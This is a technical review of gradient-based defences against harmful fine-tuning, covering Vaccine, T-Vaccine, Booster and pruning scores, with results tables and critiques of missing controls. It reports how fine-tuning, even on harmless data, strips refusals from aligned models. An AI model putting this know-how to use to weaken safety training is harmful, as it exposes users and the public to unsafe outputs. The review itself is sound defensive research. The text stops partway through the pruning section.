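# Choosing safety-critical layers, parameters and training examples by gradient scores in defences against harmful fine-tuning

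## The attack, the data and the two gradient scores

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a language model's safety behaviour. Developers first train a model on a large body of text and then align it, which means training it to follow instructions and to refuse requests for help with, say, weapons or fraud. Someone may then fine-tune the aligned model on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job. This can undo the refusals, whether or not anyone intended it. One family of defences uses gradients, the quantities that guide training, to score layers, weights or training examples by how much they matter for safety, and then acts only on those with the highest or lowest scores.

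### The service and the attack

Most research on harmful fine-tuning assumes a hosted service. A customer uploads example prompts with the answers they want, the provider trains its own aligned model on them, and the customer uses the result through a programming interface without access to the weights (the numbers that make up the model). OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets the minimum at 10 examples and mentions gains with 50 to 100 examples. OpenAI is winding this service down. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Microsoft documents a similar hosted service, and anyone with the hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

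Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, set out the threat model that most papers share. The user controls only the uploaded data. The provider controls the training algorithm and its settings, and may filter or alter the data. A share p of the user data, called the harmful ratio, consists of harmful prompts with harmful answers; when p = 0, the data look entirely harmless. Some users attack on purpose, for example a customer who wants the provider's own servers to produce harmful text so that the provider faces the legal consequences. Huang, Hu and colleagues judge that users more often pick up the harmful examples by accident and cannot or do not filter them out. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) emphasises that a jailbreak interferes only when someone prompts the model, whereas harmful fine-tuning changes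 the weights.

Fine-tuning can make a model unsafe even when p = 0. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of two aligned models for five passes on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. The share of harmful prompts from the HEx-PHI benchmark that received unsafe answers rose from 6.20% to 75.40% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.27% to 63.60% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also fell from 68.64% to 55.01%. Qwen lost under five points on MMLU but became less safe by almost as much as Llama, so general damage to the model cannot fully explain the loss of safety.

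Fine-tuning on harmless data can severely weaken a model's safety or barely affect it, and the choice of data and the training settings probably both matter. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model for five passes on school mathematics problems, and its attack success rate rose only from 1.5% to 7.6%. The rate reached 28.5% with database code and 95.5% with 100 openly harmful examples. Huang and colleagues saw little change when they trained a Llama-2 model on SST2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. Toxicity detectors catch explicitly harmful text, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) observes. Harmless examples contain none, so the provider cannot use these detectors to find the ones that weaken safety.

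### Where the provider can step in, and with what data

The provider can first defend the model during alignment, before any customer fine-tunes it. Researchers usually assume that the provider then has alignment data, which pair harmful prompts with safe answers, and harmful data, which pair harmful prompts with harmful answers. It has no user data yet, so it has to simulate the attack. One way is to add a perturbation, a small bounded change, to the model's internal states during alignment so that the model learns to withstand later drift. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents T-Vaccine, which does this only in layers that it picks by a gradient score. The provider needs to do this work only once, because every later request builds on the same hardened model. However, *Antibody* (2026) cautions that a defence fixed in advance may fail against a long training run or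 a large learning rate. For a model with public weights, alignment is also the provider's last chance to add a defence, since it has no control over the model after release.

During the user's fine-tuning, the provider also holds the user data and can filter them, mix in alignment data, freeze part of the model or limit how far the weights move. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) state the usual assumption that the provider cannot separate harmful examples from harmless ones. This assumption is in tension with filtering, which works only if some score separates the two at least partly. Defences at this stage also add computation to each fine-tuning request.

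After fine-tuning, the provider has the finished weights and can test or repair them. *Antibody* counts this as an advantage, since other defences may work only under certain training settings, and a provider that acts last decides what it releases. Zhang and colleagues argue that existing repair methods are limited by their reliance on calibration sets, the samples used to work out what to undo. OpenAI tests each tuned model at this stage in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. Passing such a test is evidence about the prompts it includes, not a guarantee that the model is safe. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the field still lacks reliable ways to certify that an aligned model stays aligned after local fine-tuning.

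The assumption that the provider's harmful data resembles the attacker's deserves suspicion at every stage. Huang and colleagues insist that the two sets contain different examples, because otherwise the results would not show that the defence works. In practice, the different examples often come from the same source. In the *Surgery* experiments, the defender's harmful data and the simulated attack both come from one collection built on the public BeaverTails dataset. A real provider would know less about the style of the attack.

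### Layers, losses and gradients

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers. The model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which every layer then revises. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, which some papers call the hidden embedding. The model uses the hidden state at the last layer to compute a probability for each possible next token.

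The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For a prompt x and a wanted answer y it is

L = −log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y. An answer with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 a loss of about 4.6. Fine-tuning lowers the average loss on the user data. Nothing in the formula refers to refusals, so nothing in it preserves them, and the *Lifecycle* survey gives this as the reason why harmless fine-tuning can erode safety: the objective rewards doing the task.

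A gradient gives, for each variable such as a weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that variable increases slightly. In its simplest form, a training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. The gradient also depends on the data used to compute the loss. A model's gradient on alignment data is called the safety gradient, and it differs from the gradients on harmful data and on user data. One can also take the gradient with respect to hidden states instead of weights. Two methods that both rank layers "by gradient" may therefore be using different quantities, so comparing them requires knowing which data and which variables each one uses.

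LoRA (low-rank adaptation) complicates this further. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains only an addition to it, so that the model uses W + BA, up to a scaling constant, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The addition has low rank and W stays the same, although Microsoft, which uses LoRA in its service, describes the method as approximating the original matrix with a lower-rank one. A gradient with respect to A and B is not the gradient with respect to W, so scores computed with LoRA need not agree with scores computed when W itself is trained.

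LoRA also weakens the attack, at least early on. When Guo and colleagues repeated their Alpaca experiment with LoRA on the Llama model, the attack success rate was 2.40% after 100 examples, lower than before training, and 44.80% after 5,000. A defence tested only with LoRA and a few hundred examples may therefore look effective because the attack was weak.

### Size and direction

Take a gradient g with entries g₁ to gₙ. Its norm is its length:

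‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

The cosine between two gradients g and h compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

cos(g, h) = (g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + … + gₙhₙ) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

T-Vaccine scores a layer by the norm of the gradient of the loss on harmful data with respect to that layer's hidden states. The cosine compares two gradients and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). How to read it depends on which gradient is used as the reference. For a training example, a high cosine with a gradient from harmful data is a bad sign, while a high cosine with the safety gradient is a good one.

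Gradients with two components are enough to show how norm and cosine differ. The gradient (3, 4) has norm √(9 + 16) = 5, and (0.3, 0.4) has norm 0.5, a tenth as large. Their cosine is (0.9 + 1.6) / (5 × 0.5) = 1, so they point in the same direction. The gradients (3, 4) and (−4, −3) both have norm 5, so they tie in a ranking by norm, but their cosine is (−12 − 12) / 25 = −0.96, which means they point in nearly opposite directions.

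Suppose (3, 4) is the gradient of the user's task and (−4, −3) is the safety gradient. A small step that subtracts η times the task gradient changes the safety loss by about −η times the sum of products in the cosine's numerator. Here that is −η × (−24) = 24η, so the safety loss rises. If the safety gradient were (0.3, 0.4), the same step would lower the safety loss by about 2.5η. If it were (−0.04, −0.03), the cosine would still be −0.96, but the loss would rise by only about 0.24η, a hundredth of the rise in the first case. The norm therefore measures how strongly a loss reacts, but whether a given update helps or hurts depends on the cosine, which measures whether two updates agree regardless of their size. Both scores describe the model at one moment and hold for small steps, but fine-tuning takes many steps and the gradients change along the way.

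### Measuring the damage

The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a moderation model, a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, marks as unsafe. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. Lower is better for both. Fine-tuning accuracy is the model's accuracy on the user's own task after fine-tuning, such as the percentage of mathematics problems it answers correctly. It is measured because a defence could score well on the first two measures by stopping the model from learning anything. It is not a reliable sign of an attack, since Huang and colleagues found that mixing more harmful data into the user data barely changed it.

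In practice the two safety measures overlap. Guo and colleagues report an attack success rate but compute it as the share of answers that a judge, the language model GPT-4o mini, finds unsafe. Other groups ask GPT-4 to grade harmfulness on a five-point scale, or search the answers for set phrases. The choice affects the results even for untuned models. On HEx-PHI prompts, Guo and colleagues report nearly equal rates of 6.20% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 7.27% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues, who used the HarmBench classifier as judge, report 1.5% and 12.1%, so Qwen's rate is eight times Llama's. Settings other than the judge may also have differed. Llama's figure is lower in the second set and Qwen's is higher, so no constant correction can convert one set into the other. A defence with a reported rate of 5% in one paper is therefore not necessarily better than one with 10%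 in another, and only comparisons that use the same judge, prompts and starting model are strong evidence.

### What selection takes for granted

Any method that uses gradients to pick layers, weights or examples and then acts on them relies on three assumptions. Safety behaviour has to be at least partly localised, the score has to find the right place, and acting there has to protect the model even though training on the customer's data keeps changing everything else. If one assumption fails, the later ones are of little use.

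Huang and colleagues list several defences that start from the observation that only a subset of parameters carries the safety function, and they call the connection between these methods "strong but mysterious". They leave open whether the principle holds universally. Existing results already give some reason for doubt. Guo and colleagues find the sharpest safety-specific change in the final layers, while the gradient norm in T-Vaccine ranks the last ten of 32 layers lowest. These results do not outright contradict each other, because the two groups measured different quantities, but they show that which layers count as "the safety layers" depends on the score.

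In T-Vaccine, Liu and colleagues conjecture that the gradient norm identifies the safety-critical layers. They borrow the idea from research on sparse training, where the norm indicates how important a group of parameters is for a given dataset. A large norm on harmful data shows that the harmful loss is sensitive to changes in a layer, but not that refusals depend on that layer in particular.

Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by the cosine between each example's gradient and a gradient from harmful data. They then trained the Llama model on the 100 examples with the lowest cosine, which should have been the safest. The attack success rate was 52.70%, compared with 76.20% for 100 random examples. The cosine therefore helped identify safer examples, but the model still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful prompts.

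## Ranking layers by gradient norm and perturbing the chosen ones

T-Vaccine modifies an earlier defence, Vaccine, which perturbs the hidden states of every layer during alignment. T-Vaccine ranks the layers by gradient norm and, at each training step, perturbs and trains only a few of them. The only way to judge whether the ranking helps is to compare T-Vaccine's results with Vaccine's.

### Vaccine: a perturbation at every layer

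Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, ran the same alignment data through Llama-2-7B before and after fine-tuning and measured the length of the difference between the hidden states. They call this difference harmful embedding drift. Both the drift and the harmful score grew as they raised the harmful ratio. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weight matrix from W to W + ΔW, the layer's output for an input x changes from Wx to Wx + ΔWx, and ΔWx is the drift. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the shifted hidden states no longer carry the right information about the prompt, so the refusals fail. Their evidence is that drift, alignment loss and harmful score rise together, which could happen because drift causes the failure or because drift is a side effect of whatever else the new weights do.

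Vaccine trains the model to give the safe answer even when its hidden states shift. It looks for weights w that solve

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w, ε)

where L is the average loss on alignment data and ε = (ε₁, …, ε₃₂) holds one perturbation for each of the 32 layers. The inner maximum is the worst shift of total length ρ, and the outer minimum makes the model as safe as possible under that shift. Solving the inner problem exactly would be expensive, so Huang and colleagues approximate it. For small shifts, adding ε_l at layer l raises the loss by about the sum of products of ε_l and g_l, where g_l is the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to that layer's hidden state. For a fixed total length, this rise is largest when ε points the same way as the gradient, which gives

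ε_l = ρ g_l / √(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + … + ‖g₃₂‖²)

The denominator is the norm of all the layers' gradients joined end to end. The limit ρ therefore applies to the whole model, and layers with larger gradients get a larger share of it.

Each training step takes two passes through the model. In the first, Vaccine runs a batch of alignment data forward and backward to obtain the gradients g_l and computes the perturbations ε_l from them. In the second, it runs the same batch again, adds ε_l to the output of each layer, and computes the gradient with respect to the weights. It updates the weights with that gradient and discards the perturbations, so the finished model contains none. On Llama-2-7B, the extra pass roughly doubled the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, but added only 0.12 GB of memory.

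Vaccine had a modest benefit in the original experiments. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on 1,000 examples, mostly SST2 sentiment data, and set the proportion of harmful examples to five values from 0 to 0.2. The average harmful score was 53.24 with ordinary supervised training on alignment data and 46.44 with Vaccine. Accuracy on the sentiment task fell by one point.

They also tested whether the direction of the perturbation matters by replacing it with random noise. Noise with a variance of 0.005 gave a harmful score of 56.00 and an accuracy of 73.80%, whereas the gradient-based perturbation with ρ = 2 gave 49.00 and 93.60%. Stronger noise lowered the harmful score to 37.20, but accuracy dropped to 56.40%, barely better than guessing between two labels. The gradient is clearly worth computing here. A similar control for T-Vaccine would choose the layers at random instead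 of by rank.

### How T-Vaccine chooses layers

T-Vaccine begins by running harmful data through the model. For each layer l it computes the norm s_l of the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's hidden state. It then divides each norm by the sum of all of them:

p_l = s_l / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₃₂)

For example, if a model's four layers have gradient norms of 6, 3, 2 and 1, T-Vaccine divides each norm by their sum, 12, to get sampling probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08. It keeps these probabilities for K training steps, 200 by default, and then recomputes them because the gradients change as the model learns.

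At every step the algorithm draws a few layers at random with these probabilities, by default 8 of 32. It therefore still perturbs layers with small norms, but less often. If it draws two layers from the small model one after the other without replacement, it perturbs the layer with the largest norm in about 81% of steps and the layer with the smallest norm in about 21%.

At each step, T-Vaccine freezes the layers it did not draw, so they receive neither a perturbation nor a weight update. It runs Vaccine's two passes with alignment data on the drawn layers, but the denominator that scales the perturbations includes only those layers' gradient norms. Suppose the alignment gradients at four layers have norms of 3, 4, 12 and 0. If all four layers take part, the denominator is √(9 + 16 + 144 + 0) = 13, and the first two layers get perturbations of length 3ρ/13 ≈ 0.23ρ and 4ρ/13 ≈ 0.31ρ. If T-Vaccine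 draws only those two, the denominator is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the lengths are 0.6ρ and 0.8ρ.

So with the same ρ, each of the two layers moves 2.6 times as far under T-Vaccine as under Vaccine. But the perturbation as a whole raises the loss less. To first order, the increase is ρ times the denominator, or 13ρ when all four layers are perturbed and 5ρ when only the two are. Any comparison of the two methods therefore involves a difference in the strength of the perturbation as well as its location.

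T-Vaccine picks layers using the gradient from harmful data but computes the perturbation using the gradient from alignment data, and the two gradients can rank layers differently. In the example, the third layer has by far the largest alignment gradient, so Vaccine would give it most of the perturbation, 0.92ρ. But its harmful-data gradient norm is only 2, so T-Vaccine picks it on the first draw with a probability of one in six. The method doesn't guarantee that the layers where the harmful loss is most sensitive are also the ones where the safe answers are most fragile.

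### Results on four models

Liu and colleagues aligned each model on 2,000 safe examples for 20 passes and used 200 harmful examples to compute the norms. They trained with LoRA at rank 8. With batches of 10, alignment took 4,000 steps, so with the default K = 200 they computed the probabilities 20 times. The simulated user then submitted 1,000 examples, by default SST2 data with a harmful ratio of 0.1. The comparison includes plain alignment, Vaccine and TAR, a defence that trains adversarially against harmful data during alignment.

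Harmful scores and peak alignment memory for Llama-2-7B were as follows.

| Defence | Memory (GB) | Average score | p = 0 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alignment | 33.76 | 39.49 | 1.00 | 14.37 | 30.94 | 71.89 | 79.24 |
| TAR | 45.50 | 24.07 | 0.40 | 11.38 | 19.16 | 35.73 | 53.69 |
| Vaccine | 34.25 | 27.95 | 1.20 | 9.18 | 23.75 | 45.71 | 59.88 |
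| T-Vaccine | 23.45 | 19.76 | 0.80 | 4.39 | 14.97 | 30.34 | 48.30 |

T-Vaccine had the lowest harmful score wherever the user data contained harmful examples, and it used about a third less memory than Vaccine. But when 40% of the user data was harmful, the model still gave unsafe answers to almost half of the harmful prompts.

T-Vaccine's lead over Vaccine was wider on two other tasks. It scored 9.58 against Vaccine's 27.54 on AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, and 17.96 against 34.33 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both defences reduced accuracy on the customer's task. On GSM8K, the model solved 17.60% of the problems after plain alignment but 14.00% after either Vaccine or T-Vaccine. Average accuracy on SST2 fell less, from 94.44% after plain alignment to 91.96% after T-Vaccine.

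Besides those for Llama-2-7B, only the Gemma-2-2B results clearly support choosing layers over perturbing all of them. On Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, T-Vaccine reduced the harmful score from 68.26 under plain alignment to 25.55, compared with 34.13 for Vaccine. The model still gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the harmful prompts, and sentiment accuracy fell by about four points. On Vicuna-7B, T-Vaccine scored 4.02, only slightly better than Vaccine's 4.59. On Qwen2-7B, plain alignment already scored 2.59, which left little room for improvement. T-Vaccine scored 2.40, a difference of one answer if the test used about 500 prompts, as the Vaccine experiments did.

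Liu and colleagues also varied the number of layers drawn at each step:

| Layers drawn | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 20.36 | 14.97 | 14.17 | 15.77 | 14.37 | 14.17 |
| Fine-tuning accuracy (%) | 92.20 | 92.40 | 92.40 | 92.80 | 91.60 | 91.20 |
| Memory (GB) | 20.97 | 23.45 | 25.19 | 26.99 | 29.80 | 29.97 |

Five layers were too few. From eight upwards, the harmful score hardly changed while memory use kept rising, so eight is a sensible default. The flat scores are also hard to explain with the theory behind the method. If T-Vaccine sampled all 32 layers, it would be the same as Vaccine except for the value of ρ, and Vaccine scored 23.75. So if perturbing low-norm layers does the damage, the score must worsen by about nine points somewhere between 17 and 32 layers, a range the test did not cover.

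### How much the single runs can bear

The tests of the other settings give a sense of how much these scores vary. When Liu and colleagues raised ρ from 1 to 6 in steps of one, the harmful scores were 14.77, 16.17, 14.97, 19.76, 10.56 and 16.57. It is hard to see why ρ = 5 would work nearly twice as well as ρ = 4 and much better than ρ = 6. Chance variation between training runs seems a more likely explanation, but the preprint reports no repeated runs to check this.

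The size of the harmful dataset had a similarly erratic effect. The score was 13.97 with 100 examples, 18.76 with 300 and 15.17 with 400. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger set makes the estimate of each layer's importance less accurate. But averaging over more examples normally makes an estimate steadier, so chance again seems a better explanation.

A difference of three or four points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence. The gap between T-Vaccine and Vaccine is better supported. On Llama-2-7B, every variant of T-Vaccine in these tests scored below Vaccine's 23.75, including the one with ρ = 2, the value that Liu and colleagues used for Vaccine. The gap also held for all three tasks. T-Vaccine still had one advantage, because Liu and colleagues explored its settings on this benchmark but ran Vaccine with a value of ρ from its original paper, which used different alignment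 data.

### Whether the norm finds the right layers

The case for the gradient norm rests on two plots for Llama-2-7B. The first shows how the harmful score changed as Liu and colleagues perturbed more layers, starting with the first few. The score was lowest, at 14.60, when they perturbed around 20 layers, and rose to 23.75 when they perturbed all 32. The second plot shows the norm of the harmful-data gradient at each layer, which is clearly smaller in the last ten layers than in the first 20. Liu and colleagues infer that a defence can use the norm to identify which layers to leave unperturbed.

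But the first plot also includes a simpler defence, which perturbs the first 20 layers without ranking them. It scored 14.60 and T-Vaccine scored 14.97, a difference of about two answers on 500 test prompts. At its default settings, the norm-based sampling therefore only matches a fixed block of layers on safety. Several other settings scored below 14.60, but only ρ = 5 did so by a point or more. Its score of 10.56 looks like chance, because the neighbouring values of ρ scored 19.76 and 16.57.

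T-Vaccine's clearest advantage over training the block of 20 layers is that it uses less memory. It uses 23.45 GB with its default of eight layers and 29.97 GB when it draws 17, so training the block would probably take at least 29.97 GB. The saving comes from drawing few layers at a time, which does not require a gradient score. A provider could draw eight layers at random from the first 20, or from all 32, and expect to save about as much memory.

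Neither the main text nor the appendix of the 2024 preprint includes that experiment, which is the obvious control. Without it, the improvement over Vaccine could come from perturbing fewer layers at a time, regardless of which layers are chosen. The next place to look for it is the journal version, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025 in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*.

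The two plots also agree only on a broad contrast between the last ten layers and the earlier ones. This offers no evidence for the formula's assumption that a layer with twice the norm of its neighbour deserves twice the sampling probability. In the refresh test, recomputing the probabilities every 100 steps gave a harmful score of 16.97, and every 600 steps gave 15.57, with scores from 14.57 to 16.97 at the intervals between them. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker result at 100 steps to an unstable choice of layers, but recomputing every 300 steps gave the same score. Either the ranking barely changes during alignment, or its details do not matter much.

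Another reason to doubt that the norm measures safety in particular is that the second plot uses only harmful data. A change to an early hidden state passes through many later layers and can grow as it does, so early layers might have larger gradient norms on almost any text. If harmless text such as cooking recipes produced the same slope, the score would mostly reflect a layer's depth. Computing the norms on harmless data would test this directly and take only minutes.

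### Freezing and perturbing are two changes

T-Vaccine differs from Vaccine in which layers it perturbs and also in which layers it trains. Liu and colleagues always made both changes together, except perhaps in the test of the first 20 layers, where they do not specify whether the remaining 12 were trainable. For Llama-2-7B at a harmful ratio of 0.1, the evidence looks like this:

| Layers trained per step | Layers perturbed per step | Harmful score | Memory (GB) |
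|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | None (plain alignment) | 30.94 | 33.76 |
| All 32 | All 32 (Vaccine) | 23.75 | 34.25 |
| Not specified | First 20 | 14.60 | Not reported |
| 8 sampled | The same 8 (T-Vaccine) | 14.97 | 23.45 |
| 8 sampled | None | No test | No test |
| All 32 | 8 sampled | No test | No test |

The table's memory figures are enough to separate the effect of perturbing fewer layers from the effect of freezing. Vaccine uses only 0.49 GB more than plain alignment, so perturbing fewer layers can save at most about half a gigabyte. T-Vaccine uses 10.80 GB less than Vaccine, so more than 95% of the saving must come from freezing. Liu and colleagues say that perturbing all layers adds significant memory overhead, but their own measurements do not support that.

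At rank 8, LoRA adds 65,536 trainable parameters to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Even if it covered four such matrices in all 32 layers, it would train about 8.4 million parameters. Storing these, their gradients and the two running averages that the optimiser keeps for each would take about 0.13 GB, so they can account for at most that much of the memory saving. The rest has to come from activations, the intermediate results that a layer stores on the forward pass so that the backward pass can compute its weight gradients. A frozen layer can skip much of this storage.

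Plain alignment could save memory in the same way. A provider that froze most layers at each step and perturbed nothing should need no more than T-Vaccine's 23.45 GB. Smaller batches also reduce activation memory. Liu and colleagues say T-Vaccine is the first defence that can align a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB. Their memory figures are consistent with this, although they ran the experiments on a 48 GB card with a batch size of 10.

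The safety results don't separate the effect of perturbing fewer layers from the effect of training fewer. Liu and colleagues attribute the better scores to sparing some layers from excess perturbation, but those layers also received fewer weight updates, which could itself affect the scores. With eight layers trained per step, the average layer is trained in only a quarter of the steps, so alignment changes the model differently even without perturbation. The two missing rows of the table would separate these explanations. If all 32 layers kept training while the first 20 were perturbed, the fall from 23.75 to 14.60 would be good evidence that perturbing the last layers does harm. If the other 12 were frozen, the fall would have the same two possible causes as the T-Vaccine result.

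### Booster: flattening the harmful loss in all the weights

A defence can also simulate the attack on the weights themselves and never choose layers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, from the group that developed Vaccine, start with the observation that each training step on harmful data lowers the harmful loss. They want an aligned model on which such a step achieves little. During alignment they minimise

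f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖)]

Here f is the loss on alignment data and h is the loss on harmful data. The expression inside h on the right is the model after one simulated attack step of length α. The bracket is therefore the drop in harmful loss from that step, and λ is the weight on that drop.

For a small step, the bracket is about α‖∇h(w)‖. If the harmful gradient has a norm of 5 and α is 0.1, one attack step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5. Booster thus reduces the norm of the harmful gradient across all the trainable weights. T-Vaccine also computes a gradient norm from harmful data, but it takes the gradient with respect to hidden states and uses the norm only to choose which layers to perturb. Huang and colleagues note that their penalty resembles earlier gradient-norm penalties, which other researchers used to help models generalise.

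Differentiating the bracket exactly would require second derivatives, which are very expensive for a large model. Booster leaves them out and takes three passes per step: one for the gradient of f, one for the harmful gradient at the current weights, and one for the harmful gradient at the weights after the simulated attack. It then updates the original weights with

∇f(w) + λ [∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)]

where w′ stands for the weights after the simulated attack. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the finished model on partly harmful data, the harmful loss behaved as the design intended. It started lower than after plain alignment but then fell slowly, and after 2,000 steps the plainly aligned model had the lower harmful loss of the two.

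On Llama-2-7B with SST2 data and a harmful ratio of 0.1, Booster had a harmful score of 8.30, compared with 28.30 for Vaccine and 33.70 for plain alignment. Booster's fine-tuning accuracy was 93.23%, slightly higher than that of plain alignment. Averaged over harmful ratios from 0 to 0.2, the harmful score was 10.94 for Booster and 28.20 for Vaccine.

Booster's results show that an alignment-stage defence can greatly reduce the harmful score without selecting any layers. They do not show that Booster is better than T-Vaccine, because neither group tested the other's method and their set-ups differed. Huang and colleagues used 5,000 alignment and 5,000 harmful examples and LoRA at rank 32, while Liu and colleagues used 2,000 and 200 examples and rank 8. On Qwen2-7B, with the same task, harmful ratio and number of user examples, plain alignment had a harmful score of 2.59 in the T-Vaccine experiments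 and 25.50 in the Booster experiments, where Booster reduced it to 1.60. T-Vaccine therefore had little room for improvement on Qwen2-7B because of the training set-up, not the model.

Booster did worse than other defences on some datasets. Its harmful score on GSM8K was 6.40, compared with 3.70 for Vaccine. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, it scored 36.70, only slightly better than plain alignment at 40.70. Lisa, a defence that acts during the user's fine-tuning, scored 14.30. Booster was also less effective against longer attacks. Its harmful score rose to 50.90 when the number of user examples increased from 1,000 to 2,500 at the same harmful ratio. This fits the warning in *Antibody* about defences fixed before the user's training begins.

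Booster also needs careful tuning. The defaults are λ = 5 and α = 0.1. The harmful score was 77.20 with λ = 100 and 72.40 with α = 0.5, so a badly tuned Booster is far worse than no defence. More harmful data helps up to a point. The score was 54.00 with 20 examples, 5.10 with 50 and 4.00 with the full 5,000. The main experiment reports 8.30 for what appear to be the same settings as the 5,000-example test, so chance variation of a few points seems to affect these experiments as well.

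Booster took 1.86 hours to align the model, compared with 0.54 for plain alignment and 1.06 for Vaccine. It also needed 8.53 GB more memory than plain alignment, whereas T-Vaccine, in its own set-up, needed 10.31 GB less. That difference may decide which method a provider with one small graphics card chooses, but it matters less to a company that aligns a model once and then serves thousands of customers.

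### Combining the two perturbations

Vaccine shifts hidden states and Booster simulates a change in the weights, so a provider can use both in the same training step. Huang and colleagues tested this in the Booster paper with only 500 alignment examples. Averaged over five sizes of user dataset, the harmful score was 62.12 for Vaccine, 45.08 for Booster and 41.20 for the combination, which had the lowest score at every size. Most of the protection came from Booster, since adding Vaccine to it lowered the average score by only 3.88 points. The combination's accuracy was 0.74 points lower than Booster's alone.

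In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) built a similar hybrid called VaccineBooster. Each step takes about four passes. The algorithm computes the harmful gradient at the current weights, simulates the attack step, computes the harmful gradient again and restores the weights. It then uses two passes on alignment data to find and apply the hidden-state perturbations, and adds the two resulting gradients.

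One detail sets it apart from Vaccine. The hybrid normalises each layer's perturbation separately:

ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖g_l‖

Every layer then gets a perturbation of length ρ, however small its gradient. In the four-layer example, the first three layers would each get ρ instead of 0.23ρ, 0.31ρ and 0.92ρ. Over 32 layers, the total length is √32 × ρ, or about 5.7ρ. This reverses T-Vaccine's approach by strengthening the perturbation at the layers where the loss is least sensitive. If excess perturbation of unimportant layers weakens a defence, it should weaken the hybrid.

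The experiment is too small to establish whether VaccineBooster works better than either of its parts. Akram and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples, and tested each version on ten harmful prompts. VaccineBooster refused two of them, a version with only the Vaccine part refused three, and a version with only the Booster part refused five. But when a moderation model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, VaccineBooster's were the least harmful at 0.315, followed by the Booster part at 0.401 and the Vaccine part at 0.411. Akram and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off in which perturbing hidden states makes the content milder and the weight-level term preserves refusals.

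The paper acknowledges that this claim has little support. A second run of VaccineBooster with identical settings refused 40% of the prompts instead of 20%. The difference between five refusals in ten and two in ten is not statistically significant (p = 0.35), and there is no model with ordinary alignment for comparison. The effect of ρ on content has more support. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, though not steadily.

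Akram and colleagues use a default λ of 0.001, and they do not discuss whether this is so low that the weight-level term may have had almost no influence on training. The default in the original Booster experiments was 5,000 times higher, and even λ = 0.1 left the harmful score at 25.60 in those experiments. The refusal rate is consistent with a negligible influence, since it stayed between 30% and 40%, a difference of one prompt out of ten, as Akram and colleagues raised λ from 0.0001 to 0.1.

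## Choosing single weights, then freezing or restoring them

At each step, T-Vaccine trains or freezes whole layers, each of which holds about 200 million weights in Llama-2-7B. Other researchers score weights one by one, using methods from pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied these scores to safety and found that deleting under 3% of a model's weights could remove most of its refusals. However, freezing the weights with the highest safety scores did not stop fine-tuning from removing refusals. Later studies largely support the deletion result but disagree about freezing.

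### Scoring a weight by the effect of deleting it

SNIP, a pruning score, estimates how much the loss would change if someone deleted a weight, which means setting it to zero. For a weight w with gradient g, the score is

SNIP = |w × g|

Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, so the loss changes by about −w × g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. The score is the size of that change, so a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.04 scores 0.02. Wei and colleagues compute the score for each example and then take the average. If they averaged the signed changes instead, a weight whose deletion raised the loss on one refusal by 0.3 and lowered it on another by 0.3 would score zero.

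For safety, these methods use the safety gradient, whereas T-Vaccine uses a gradient from harmful data. SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight w to rank weights by the damage that deleting them would do. A weight of 0.01 with a large gradient gets a low score because deleting it changes it by only 0.01. Fine-tuning could change the same weight much more, so it may do its damage through weights that SNIP ranks low.

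The estimate also treats the loss as a straight line between w and zero. Suppose the loss on an example is (w − 2)² and training has brought w to 2. The gradient is then 0 and so is the score, but deleting the weight would raise the loss from 0 to 4.

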